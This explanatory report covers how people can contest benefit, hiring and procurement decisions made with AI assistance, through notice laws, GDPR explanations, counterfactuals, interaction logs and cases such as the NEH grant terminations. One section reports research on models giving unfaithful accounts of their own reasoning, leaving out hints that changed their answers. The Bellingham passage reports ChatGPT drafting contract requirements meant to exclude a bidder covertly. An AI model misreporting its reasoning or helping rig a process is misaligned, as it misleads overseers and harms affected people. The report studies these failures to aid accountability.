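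Salient might have lost the protest even with proof that the agency used AI. GAO will sustain a protest only if the bidder would have had a substantial chance of winning without the error. Here GAO assumed for the sake of argument that both of Salient's low ratings should have been high. Salient would then have matched Omni on quality, but its price would still have been about $78 million higher, and the agency had already turned down another bidder in that position. This reasoning depends on Omni's ratings being sound. Evidence that a faulty tool had rated both companies would have cast doubt on those ratings too, but Salient had none.

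### The "high-impact" label

Federal agencies outside the Department of Defense follow rules that could, in principle, give bidders more information. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memos, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. According to Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0 Era Requirements* (2025), agencies must update an inventory of their AI uses every year and take extra precautions with "high-impact" uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment and continued monitoring. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

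The high-impact label affects what bidders can learn because these precautions produce documents. If an agency gives its bid-evaluation tool the label, there should be test results and an assessment to ask for, but otherwise there may be only a line in the inventory. In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, Timm (2026) counted more than 50 uses of generative or similar AI for procurement or administrative work in the civilian agencies' inventories. Agencies had labelled only one of them high-impact, a tool for deciding claims at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Those without the label included a Department of Health and Human Services tool listed as "assisting reviews and co-drafting technical evaluation documents".

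Timm, who represents contractors in bid protests, overstates the case in saying there is "no doubt" that evaluating bids with generative AI is high-impact. An agency could reply that a tool which checks formatting, or drafts text that evaluators then rewrite, isn't a principal basis for any decision. That reply is less convincing the closer the tool comes to identifying weaknesses or ranking bids, because those findings largely determine who wins. But the agency itself decides whether the use is high-impact, and the answer depends largely on how it describes the evaluators' role.

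Bid-checking tools have received low-impact labels before. A General Services Administration inventory archived in January 2025 (GSA, 2025) describes CALI, a tool meant to check proposals for format, forms and compliance with requirements before evaluators reviewed its results. The inventory lists CALI as retired and, under the categories then in use, as affecting neither rights nor safety.

Timm also reads the memos as requiring civilian agencies to tell bidders in the solicitation (the document inviting bids) when a use of AI is high-impact. This is doubtful for most bidders, because M-25-22 governs purchases of AI, so its disclosure rules are mainly for companies selling AI to the government. An agency that must tell a software vendor about a planned high-impact use does not obviously have to tell a road builder that it will use software to read the builder's bid.

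The memos exempt the Department of Defense, so a correct label would not have helped Salient. Yet the only solicitations Timm found that warn bidders about generative AI were a handful from that department, and those warnings are voluntary.

### Notice duties to workers, applicants and claimants

Individuals have stronger notice rights than companies, mostly in employment.

| Rule | Who must be told | Does it reach AI-assisted decisions? | Status in December 2026 |
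|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Workers and their representatives, before an employer uses a high-risk system at work; anyone about whom a listed high-risk system makes or helps make a decision | Yes, if the system is high-risk | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | Employees, when the employer uses AI in hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and similar decisions | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
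| New York City, Local Law 144 | Candidates for a job or promotion who live in the city, at least 10 business days before use | Only if the tool's output dominates the decision | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California privacy regulations | People facing a significant decision, before the business uses the technology | No, if the human involvement meets the rules' definition | Apply from 1 January 2027 |

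Article 26 has the best wording for an affected party because it expressly includes systems that assist a human. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and a tool that only summarises files may not count as one. Illinois has no comparable threshold. It also makes failure to give notice itself a civil rights violation, so a worker doesn't have to show that the AI discriminated. However, the notice provision refers to an "employee", so it may not cover rejected applicants, even though it lists recruitment among the relevant uses.

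California requires the most information in its notice. The business must explain how the technology works, how the business uses the output, and the person's rights to opt out and to see information about the decision. But people whose applications a recruiter properly reviewed don't get this notice.

The longest record of employers' compliance comes from New York City, and it's discouraging. For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers. They found 13 notices and 18 published bias audits, which the law also requires. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if its output is the sole basis for the decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides other conclusions, and each employer judges whether its own tool qualifies. An applicant who sees no notice can't tell whether the employer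 uses no AI, uses AI that the law doesn't cover, or is ignoring the law.

Enforcement has done little to narrow this down. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had received two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Relying on complaints will work poorly here, because the people who would have to complain are the ones the employer failed to notify.

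Benefit claimants have less protection. Article 26 will cover them in the EU once it applies. In Britain, the department in the constructed case could leave its use of AI out of the refusal letter unless the law counted the decision as solely automated. US federal policy now requires less notice than it did. The memo that M-25-21 replaced directed agencies to notify people when the use of AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a refusal of benefits. The current minimum practices for high-impact AI include human review and a chance to appeal, but no such notice.

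### Guessing from style and mistakes

People who aren't told whether AI was used look for signs of it in the decision itself. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) lists some for losing bidders, including generic or repetitive wording, unexplained inaccuracies and stock findings such as "lacks sufficient detail". It gives no evidence of how well these signs distinguish AI text from human text. The two can look alike, because officials wrote formulaic prose, often from templates, long before language models existed, and the models learned from a great deal of it.

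Formulaic wording can be weak evidence that AI was used. Suppose, for illustration, that evaluators use AI in 20% of competitions, and that formulaic wording appears in 60% of the evaluations written with AI and 40% of those written without it. Out of 100 evaluations, 12 would be formulaic and written with AI, and 32 would be formulaic and written without it. For a bidder who receives a formulaic evaluation, the chance that AI was involved would be 12 in 44, or about 27%, up from 20%. That is reason to ask the agency about it, but not nearly enough to support an allegation.

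A piece of a prompt left in an evaluator's notes would be far stronger evidence of AI use, because it has few other explanations. But a bidder usually sees those notes only after starting a protest.

Factual mistakes seem to be a stronger sign that AI was used. In response to the Adé case, the advice site Moving2Canada told applicants that details that don't match their application might suggest AI use. In a pending lawsuit, the contractor Trax blames a "classic AI hallucination" for a weakness the Army found in its bid, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026).

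A Canadian ruling from November shows how such an inference can go wrong. *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports on *Horvath v. Canada*, in which a tribunal had stripped a man of refugee status after Hungary convicted him of harassing his former partner. The tribunal member quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had "consistently held" criminal harassment to be a serious non-political crime. The Federal Court found no such sentence in any of its rulings. Nobody raised AI in the case, and the man's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, doesn't believe a tool was involved, though many readers would assume a chatbot wrote the quotation because language models are well known for inventing quotations from courts. Ivanyi thinks the member misunderstood the large volume of case law the government had submitted. The tribunal says it directs its members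 not to use AI when writing decisions.

Ivanyi won anyway, although Justice Angus Grant called it "completely unclear" how the quotation had come about. The judge didn't need to find out, because the quotation was false and purported to settle the main question the tribunal had to decide. Together with other errors, that was enough to send the case back. Ivanyi didn't need to argue that AI wrote the decision, and he couldn't have proved it.

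## Reasons and explanations

An organisation can answer in three ways when someone asks why they lost a benefit, a job or a contract. It can give reasons (the grounds for the outcome), an explanation (an account of how a system produced its output) or a justification (an argument that the outcome was right under the rules).

In the hypothetical disability case, the department's reason is that the medical evidence does not indicate a need for supervision. The explanation is that the caseworker relied on the AI tool's summary, which left out the specialist's sentence about seizures. A justification would have to show that the file contains no evidence of such a need, but it does contain some. The letter to the claimant gives only the reason.

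Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, interviewed 14 experts on the regulation and design of AI, using the French welfare agency's fraud-detection algorithm as an example. They distinguish descriptive explanations, which cover how a system works, from normative ones, which cover the rules and values behind its decisions and use. One expert objected that a description of the system doesn't show that a decision is "correct, accurate, and legit". A system can work as designed and still produce a decision that breaks the rules.

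### What the law requires

Public bodies often have to give reasons for their decisions, whether or not they used AI. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires this of the EU's own institutions. The US Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies, in most cases, to state briefly why they denied a written application. British law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but statutes and the courts' rules on fairness require them in many settings. In *South Bucks v Porter*, a 2004 planning case, the House of Lords held that the reasons must let readers understand why the decision-maker decided as it did and what it concluded on the main disputed points.

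A department can meet all these duties without mentioning a summarising tool, because they concern the grounds of the decision, not how the official reached them. The duties still help the affected party by committing the department to a position. Under a rule from the 1943 Supreme Court case *SEC v. Chenery*, American courts generally judge an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time, so the agency can't defend the decision later on new grounds. Private employers generally don't have to give rejected applicants any reasons.

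**The GDPR** goes further for automated decisions by entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" (Article 15(1)(h)). The leading ruling on that phrase is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was entitled to more. Dun & Bradstreet told her nothing new, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

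She went to court again, and the Vienna court found clear signs that the company's information was untrue. That information showed her as having very good credit, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a woman whose credit was assessed automatically had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The main purpose of that right is to let people give their side and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. According to the Court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. It could also be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

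The word "actually" matters most for someone contesting a decision because it rules out an explanation that is clear but false. Detecting such an explanation is harder. The Vienna court's expert thought the woman would need her own data, the formula and the values the company had assigned to her. To check those, she would also need a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

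Companies will want to keep much of this material secret. The Court held that a company which believes the information contains trade secrets, or other people's protected data, must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR. A company therefore can't block a request just by calling its method secret. The person may still never see the material, but an independent body can compare it with what the company told her.

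All this applies only to decisions that count as automated under Article 22, so it probably doesn't help the disability claimant.

Article 86 of the AI Act fits her case better because it allows for a human role. The decision must be based on output from a listed high-risk system and have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But a department might accurately answer that the tool summarised her file and a caseworker then assessed it, without telling her about the missing sentence. Article 86 does not expressly entitle her to the summary.

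The EU has now postponed the Act's high-risk rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay to December 2027 covers sections 1 to 3 of chapter III for the listed uses. Article 86 is in chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. A claimant could argue that the Act already lists the uses, but that argument will probably fail while the classification rules are postponed.

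The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, sets the standard closest to what an affected party needs. Article 14 requires states to ensure that information about certain systems is sufficient for people to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by" those systems and, where appropriate, the use of the systems themselves. The phrase "substantially informed by" plainly covers decisions that people make with AI assistance.

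The convention is weaker in other respects. It covers only systems that could significantly affect human rights, and states have to pass the information on to affected people only "where appropriate and applicable". It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, and it binds only states that have ratified it. States also have some choice in how they apply it to private companies. A rejected job applicant would therefore normally need a national law that puts Article 14 into practice.

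### Is a good explanation enough?

The Court of Justice ties explanation closely to contesting, and it is tempting to conclude that a good explanation is all a person needs. The argument would go like this:

1. To contest a decision, a person has to know why it went against her.
2. A good explanation tells her why, in terms she can follow.
3. Someone who knows why a decision went against her can tell whether it was wrong.
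4. So a good explanation gives her what she needs to contest it.

Giving reasons can help people contest a decision, especially when the organisation names the fact it relied on and the person knows first-hand whether it is true. Kémy Adé's refusal letter listed the job duties that had counted against her, and she knew at once that they weren't hers.

However, a person does not always need to know why an error happened. The disability claimant can trigger a review without knowing how the sentence went missing.

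An explanation can tell a person why a decision was made only if it is true and she can understand it. Dun & Bradstreet's customer received information that contradicted her profile. Even specialists can struggle to understand explanations. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) showed legal experts several standard types of explanation for a credit decision and gathered their responses through nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The sample is small, but the experts work on AI and law, and a rejected borrower is unlikely to find the same material easier.

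A person who knows why a decision went against her may still be unable to tell whether it was wrong, because an explanation can be true, clear and brief without revealing the error.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the person's data that would have changed the result, in the form "with X instead of Y, you would have succeeded." Software can generate one with little computation, and nobody has to understand how the model works internally. Most people find the idea easy to follow.

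Suppose an employer's screening tool gives applicants 10 points for each year of relevant experience and 5 for each professional certificate, and the employer interviews everyone with at least 60. An applicant has six years' experience and one certificate, so she should score 65. But the tool overlooks two years of self-employment on her CV and records only four, which gives her 45. The employer could truthfully tell her either of these things:

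| Explanation | Score after the change | Does it help her reapply? | Does it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| With four certificates instead of one, you would have had an interview | 40 + 20 = 60 | Yes | No |
| With six years' experience instead of four, you would have had an interview | 60 + 5 = 65 | Only by showing that the record is wrong | Yes |

If the explanation mentions the certificates but not her experience, she may spend a year earning three that she never needed, because she can't see that the tool has the wrong number for her experience.

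Neither explanation would help if the error were in the points. Suppose she really had four years' experience, but the employer had meant to award 15 points a year and someone had typed 10. She would again have received 45 when she should have scored 65. Both explanations would still be true of the tool without revealing the typing mistake.

Huang and Grote point out that a decision usually has many true counterfactuals and that the organisation chooses which to disclose. It may pick the ones that suit it, which they call "explanation hacking", following Sullivan and Kasirzadeh. Even an honest organisation may choose counterfactuals that don't help someone contest the decision. The usual methods look for a small change that the person could realistically make, such as gaining a qualification. But someone who suspects discrimination needs to know what would have happened if she had been of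 a different race, sex or age, even though knowing this wouldn't help her get a better decision next time.

Checking for discrimination this way can also take many counterfactuals. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still reject a person if only their race or only their sex were different, but would accept them if both were. Testing every combination of three such characteristics takes seven counterfactuals, and testing every combination of ten takes 1,023.

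Huang and Grote would let affected people ask a limited number of what-if questions, with help from a caseworker who knows the system. The job applicant could ask what would have happened with six years' experience, learn that she would have had an interview, and realise that the tool must have recorded something else. They also recommend a simpler remedy for errors in the data, which is to show people what is on file about them and ask whether it's correct.

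An odd counterfactual can seem to prove that a decision was mistaken even when it was right. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a public set of 1,000 German credit records and found an applicant whom it refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. It makes little sense to refuse the smaller loan and approve the larger one, but the mistake may be in the hypothetical approval.

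This model was chosen to illustrate overfitting, or learning accidental details of the training data. It was right 68% of the time on a dataset where 70% of the borrowers were good risks, so approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate. A competent lender's model should produce fewer such oddities, but the logical point would still apply to those it did produce.

### When equally accurate models disagree

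Developers make many choices that their data do not determine, and some are arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but make different predictions about the same person. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

Suppose a bank could have used any of ten equally good models, and seven would refuse an applicant while three would approve her. Seven models are wrong about her if the correct decision on her data is approval, and three are wrong if it is refusal, so at least 30% are wrong, though nobody knows which. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, in general, the share of models giving the minority decision is the minimum probability that a model drawn at random from such a group will be wrong about that person.

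The seven-to-three split against her shows that her result depended partly on arbitrary choices. It does not mean that her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because if refusal was the correct answer, the model that refused her was right. The authors think such evidence can justify reversing a decision, but this split looks more likely to meet the triggering standard than the overturn standard.

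A report on this disagreement is one of four things that Freiesleben and colleagues would give people. The others are:

- the personal information that the organisation used;
- a limited chance to see what the model would decide with different inputs;
- an opportunity to submit evidence that the model never considered.

The first of these would give the job applicant most of what she needs. She would see "four years", prove that she had six, and ask the employer to run the tool again. The employer trusts the tool, so it would have difficulty defending a rejection that the tool reverses once the data is correct. For the disability claimant, the chance to submit evidence matters most, although her evidence would be a sentence that the department already had.

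The authors accept that this could be expensive. The organisation would have to train several models that each met its standards for fairness and accountability, and consider whatever evidence people sent in. Access to the model could also expose proprietary information. Huang and Grote add that people who can make enough queries might reconstruct the model, extract private information from it or learn how to game it. Limiting queries reduces those risks, but also makes it less likely that someone finds the error. One expert whom Schmude and colleagues interviewed expected that institutions which did this properly would be overwhelmed with requests.

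Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest means little without such evidence, and that an organisation which can't support that right should perhaps not automate the decision. They also argue that the GDPR already entitles people to this evidence, at least for automated decisions. The argument is fairly straightforward for a person's own data and the chance to give their side, since the GDPR mentions both. It is weaker for predictive multiplicity, which they have to bring under the general right to an explanation.

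The cost objection also applies much more to training rival models than to sending people their recorded data, which is cheap. The ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* partly answers the secrecy objection, because a regulator or court can examine material that the person may not see. A harder problem is that the proposal assumes the organisation wants to get its decisions right and will change them when shown good evidence. It leaves open who should provide the evidence, and who should mediate, when the organisation does not want to cooperate.

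Predictive multiplicity doesn't apply directly to generative AI, since a benefits department can't train ten competing language models. But it could run the same prompt on the same medical file ten times. If only six of the ten summaries included the sentence about seizures, this would show that the claimant's result had depended partly on chance.

### Reasons written by a generative model

A generative model can write plausible reasons for a conclusion that someone has already reached. In the 2025 paper *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of questions whose correct answers must differ, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model gave the same answer to both and produced a coherent argument each time. GPT-4o mini did this in 13% of cases, while the best model tested, a version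 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did it in 0.04%.

Good models rarely contradict themselves on simple factual comparisons, but whether a file shows enough need for supervision is a matter of judgment, and a capable model can argue either side when asked.

Courts are wary of reasons that an organisation produces after someone challenges its decision. In *Ermakov*, a 1996 housing case, the English Court of Appeal held that late reasons should generally clarify the original ones, not replace them. AI-drafted reasons can avoid this scrutiny because they appear in the original letter, even if the AI wrote them after the official had decided to refuse.

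Asking the model what happened is not a reliable way to find out. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures don't describe current ones. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed account isn't necessarily a more accurate one.

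Another Anthropic paper from that year, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared a model's account with what researchers could trace inside it. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one, which sounded sensible but didn't match the process it had used.

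Models can also be wrong about what would have changed their own answers. In 2025, Harry Mayne and colleagues had language models produce counterfactual explanations of their own predictions. The models usually suggested changes that would have altered the result but were much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually suggested one too small to alter the result. A rejected applicant who followed such advice might be rejected again.

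If the disability claimant complains, the department might therefore ask the tool why it omitted the sentence and send her its answer. She should treat that answer as newly written text, not as a record of what happened. The department could get better evidence by moving the sentence to the first page of the file, or stating it more bluntly, and running the summary several times with and without the change. If the sentence appeared more often with the change, its position or wording had probably mattered. This would only show how the tool tends to behave, so the claimant would still need the original summary.

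### What affected people want to know

Researchers have written a great deal about what explanations should contain but have less often asked the people who would receive them. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked them in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, a study led from Delft University of Technology. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to visitors, nine with property in the Netherlands, seven in Spain and five elsewhere. The group was evenly split between people with low, medium and high knowledge of AI.

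The interviewers presented an imaginary case based on a system that Amsterdam had designed but never put into use. When someone reports a suspected illegal holiday let, the system estimates how likely the report is to be right, and officials decide what to investigate. Participants read a letter warning them of a penalty of up to €21,750. They then received an information sheet on the system's purpose, data and design. It listed factors that had raised their risk score, such as the street code (+3.87) and whether the report was anonymous (+2.5).

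Every participant most wanted to know why the system had flagged them. They couldn't learn this from the list of factors, which explained the score but didn't identify anything they had done. One participant asked for "the things I have actually missed" and added, "Don't give me these numbers." In this report's terms, participants had received an explanation but wanted reasons, with evidence. Many also wanted to see the policy behind the decision so they could check whether they had broken it.

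Few participants showed much interest in the system itself at first. Some began to question it when they imagined that they had never rented out their home, because they would then have to prove that something hadn't happened. Participants with little knowledge of AI mostly didn't want technical details because they didn't know how they would use them. Those with moderate knowledge wanted to know about the data so that they could ask about privacy and bias. Only people with experience of fairness in AI thought they could use information about the model and how its developers had built it.

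This is useful evidence of what people would ask for first, but the participants were responding to an imagined accusation. People facing a real penalty might want more information, or hire an adviser who does. The researchers recruited partly through posters at their own institution and through personal contacts, and ten of the 21 participants had a background in computer science, engineering or physics. Benefit claimants probably differ from them in technical knowledge and in how much they can spend on advice.

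People may also ask for something different from what they need to win. The landlords wanted a clear statement of what they had done wrong, and the disability claimant's refusal letter already gives her something close to that. If her own copy of the medical file were incomplete, a clearer letter would not help her find the missing sentence. She would need the file and the summary, and would have to know enough to ask for them.

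Participants often wanted help as well as documents. They preferred a human reviewer who would listen, and many suggested an independent third party who had legal and technical knowledge, knew about similar cases and could ask questions for them. Several thought that people who had received the same letter could look for patterns of error together. They also objected to having to correct the system's mistakes at all. One wanted its output to be "contested by the employees before they send you the letter".

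## The log of prompts, documents and outputs

The summary the disability claimant needs is one part of an interaction log, the stored record of a single use of a generative AI tool. A full log shows what the official asked, what material the model received and what the model wrote. It dates from the time of the decision, so it is better evidence than any explanation the tool writes later for leaving something out.

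### What a full log contains

| Field | What it holds | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | The official's request and any follow-ups | A leading question; a wrong or missing legal test |
| Standing instructions | Text that the software adds to every request | A fault that affects everyone whose file goes through the tool |
| Documents supplied | The files, as the model received them | Missing, unreadable or outdated pages; someone else's papers |
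| Passages retrieved | Extracts that search software picked from a larger file | A relevant passage that never reached the model |
| Model and version | The exact release that produced the output | Use of an unapproved model; a later rerun on a different one |
| Settings | Degree of randomness, maximum length and so on | An answer cut short; a result that depended heavily on chance |
| Every output | All answers, including discarded ones | Omissions and false statements; picking the answer that suited |
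| Time and user | Who ran the tool, and when | Reasons drafted before the decision; use by someone other than the signatory |

Officials may never see the standing instructions, which the supplier or the organisation writes once for all users.

The log should hold the text that reached the model, because this can differ from the file on the caseworker's screen. Text-recognition software may garble a faint scan, and a long file may exceed the model's input limit. Many tools search the file for passages that look relevant to the request and send only those, a technique called retrieval. If the search missed the page with the specialist's sentence, the model could not have included it.

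The log should include discarded outputs because an official can keep prompting the system until it produces an answer they like. Someone who sees only the last answer can't tell whether the official rejected others first.

### The dropped sentence, field by field

If the department kept a full log of its work on the disability claim, the claimant or her adviser could go through the 40-page medical file, mark every fact relevant to the benefit's rules and look for each one in the summary. Checking only whether the file supports each statement in the summary would miss the omission, because everything in the summary is true.

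The comparison shows that the sentence about supervision is missing, and the other fields help locate where it was lost. If the specialist's letter isn't in the text that reached the model, the fault lies in the scanning, the upload or the search. If the letter is there, the prompt is the next thing to check.

The caseworker might have asked the tool to summarise the claimant's diagnoses and treatment. If so, the model did roughly what the caseworker asked when it left out her need for supervision, which is neither. But the benefit depends on what help she needs. Personal Independence Payment, for instance, awards points to someone who needs supervision to cook a simple meal. She could argue that the caseworker asked the tool the wrong question and relied on the answer. That is a stronger ground than an error by the model, because the same prompt would produce the same omission for other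 claimants with similar needs.

If the prompt stated the legal test and asked for every mention of supervision, the model was at fault. The department would then find it hard to dismiss the sentence as a minor detail, because its own caseworker had asked for that information.

Discarded outputs could help or hurt her. Suppose the first summary included the sentence, and the caseworker then asked for a shorter one, which left it out. The department could no longer claim that the tool had kept the fact from the caseworker, but it could claim that the caseworker saw the fact and gave it little weight. The log can't show whether that is true, because it doesn't record what the caseworker read or thought.

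### The humanities grants

A US lawsuit over terminated grants is an unusually full public example of what prompts and outputs can prove. In early April 2025 the US government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, had awarded to scholars, writers and institutions. Grantees and scholarly associations sued, and on 7 May 2026 a federal court in New York ruled for them in *American Council of Learned Societies v. NEH*. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) called this the largest mass termination of grants in the agency's history.

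NEH staff first rated grants made under President Biden as high, medium, low or not applicable, based on their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) then took over the selection. According to an exhibit list published by the lead plaintiff, ACLS, Fox marked every grant that the staff had flagged as involving DEI.

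For grants that the staff had rated not applicable, Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from NEH's spreadsheet and each time asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no and a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. ACLS puts the number of descriptions at 1,162. Fox didn't define DEI, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He copied the explanations word for word into spreadsheets under the heading "DEI Rationale", which formed the basis of the final list of grants to cancel.

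ChatGPT answered that restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany was related to DEI because the work would celebrate Dutch colonial culture. It gave the same answer for a project to digitise old Boston Pops concerts and for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, because the series would recognise their contributions, but no for a programme in which veterans, serving troops and people from West Texas would read literature about war. McMahon treated the difference between these last two answers as a distinction based on race.

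The spreadsheets proved what Fox had asked ChatGPT and that it had received only the descriptions. The same words reappeared in later lists, which proved that DOGE had adopted the answers. The government argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument", and that neither Fox nor the government had identified any grant that Fox spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale.

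The grantees could not have learned any of this from their termination notices. One version said their grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and NEH was redirecting its funds "in furtherance of the President's agenda". It didn't mention DEI or ChatGPT. Even NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, whose name appeared on the notices, didn't know that Fox had used ChatGPT.

A full log would show which prompt produced each answer, which the surviving records leave uncertain. ACLS's version of the prompt ends with an instruction, missing from the judge's quotation, not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". The answer about the plastics industry contains "this description" and runs to about 170 characters, well over the limit, and the answer about the West Texas programme contains "this initiative". ChatGPT may have failed to follow its instructions,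 or Fox may have run more than one version of the prompt. The uncertainty made no difference to the ruling, but it would matter to a grantee whose project had received a no in one run and a yes in another.

### What the keyword lists and emails proved

Some of the most damaging evidence came from work Fox did without generative AI. Before he first met NEH's leaders, he was searching grant descriptions for words on a list labelled "Detection Codes", which included "Tribal", "Immigrants" and "Gay". He sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The list proved that he had used ethnicity, immigration status and sexual orientation as criteria, regardless of ChatGPT's later output.

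Cavanaugh had also emailed McDonald a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants", which helped prove that DOGE had singled out grants for their link to the previous administration. On 1 April, McDonald wrote to Fox that grants should continue if their rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded that "it's your decision". DOGE had no legal power over NEH's grants, so the email was strong evidence that the wrong people had made the decisions.

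McMahon ruled for the grantees on three constitutional and statutory grounds, and the AI records contributed more to some than to others.

| Ground | What the AI records added | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech (First Amendment) | A prompt and rationales that sorted projects by perceived viewpoint | Staff ratings; the "Biden Grants" email; testimony that no DEI-related grant could stay |
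| Equal protection (Fifth Amendment) | Rationales that cited the race, religion or sex of the people a project was about | The keyword list; Fox's testimony |
| Lack of authority | Little, beyond showing that Fox prepared the lists | McDonald's email; testimony that DOGE overruled him and sent the notices |

The ruling doesn't forbid officials to use ChatGPT when reviewing grants. McMahon wrote that it made no difference whether the classifications were coherent, because DOGE had set out to eliminate grants for the ideas it thought they expressed. She didn't decide the case on the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers, so it offers limited help to a claimant or bidder whose only evidence is an inaccurate AI output. They can cite McMahon's reasoning that officials who adopt an AI output make it their own, although she was writing about responsibility under the Constitution.

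The grantees didn't need the AI records to win a pause in the terminations. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, the court ordered the pause in July 2025, before it had seen any detail about ChatGPT, because it thought the free-speech claim was likely to succeed. The grantees had not yet persuaded the court that DOGE lacked authority, and they did so only after obtaining the government's internal records. The AI outputs were most useful for connecting a general policy to particular grants. Judge McMahon found hundreds of rationales that rested solely on a project's connection with a particular race, sex or other protected trait.

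The court ordered the government to withdraw the termination notices and permanently barred it from enforcing them, as Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process* reports. The ruling comes from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it, and the government was entitled to appeal.

### Bellingham: the purpose in the prompt

In a procurement case in Bellingham, Washington, the most important evidence was a city employee's prompts to ChatGPT, which reporters obtained through a public records request. KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to 'exclude' vendor from city contract* reports that the employee was leading the replacement of the city's utility billing software in early 2025. Staff had watched demonstrations by five suppliers and, by the employee's account, strongly preferred VertexOne. The employee wanted to avoid an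 open competition, but the city's purchasing manager insisted on the standard process.

The employee then asked ChatGPT for requirements that would "favor VertexOne over Origin Smart City", the other leading contender. ChatGPT suggested five, and two went into the final document unchanged. Later the employee asked it to tailor another requirement to "exclude origin smart city without explicitly saying so". ChatGPT had noted earlier that part of Origin's product relied on another company's platform, and it now drafted a rule against software that did so. The city used that wording unchanged too.

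At least 16 of the 350 final requirements matched ChatGPT's text word for word. That figure doesn't measure bias, because an official may have good reasons to use a chatbot's wording for an ordinary technical requirement. KNKX links three of the matching requirements to requests to favour VertexOne or exclude Origin.

A losing bidder who had only the final document would have struggled to prove any of this. Avoiding dependence on another company's platform looks like a reasonable technical preference, and ChatGPT described its own wording as neutral. But the employee had stated the purpose outright in the prompt. Andrew Hamilton, a lawyer who specialises in procurement fraud, told KNKX that such cases usually come to light through a whistleblower.

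The messages don't show that Origin would otherwise have won. The rule written to exclude Origin didn't stop it from bidding, and it came second of 13. The selection committee, which included the employee, gave VertexOne 275 points and Origin 190. Every member gave VertexOne full marks for everything except cost, and it won a five-year contract worth $2.7 million. Origin had bid $1.45 million. To show that the tailored requirements affected the result, Origin would need to know how much of the 85-point gap was due to them. The city could reply that staff had preferred VertexOne since the demonstrations, although that preference also led the employee to tailor the requirements.

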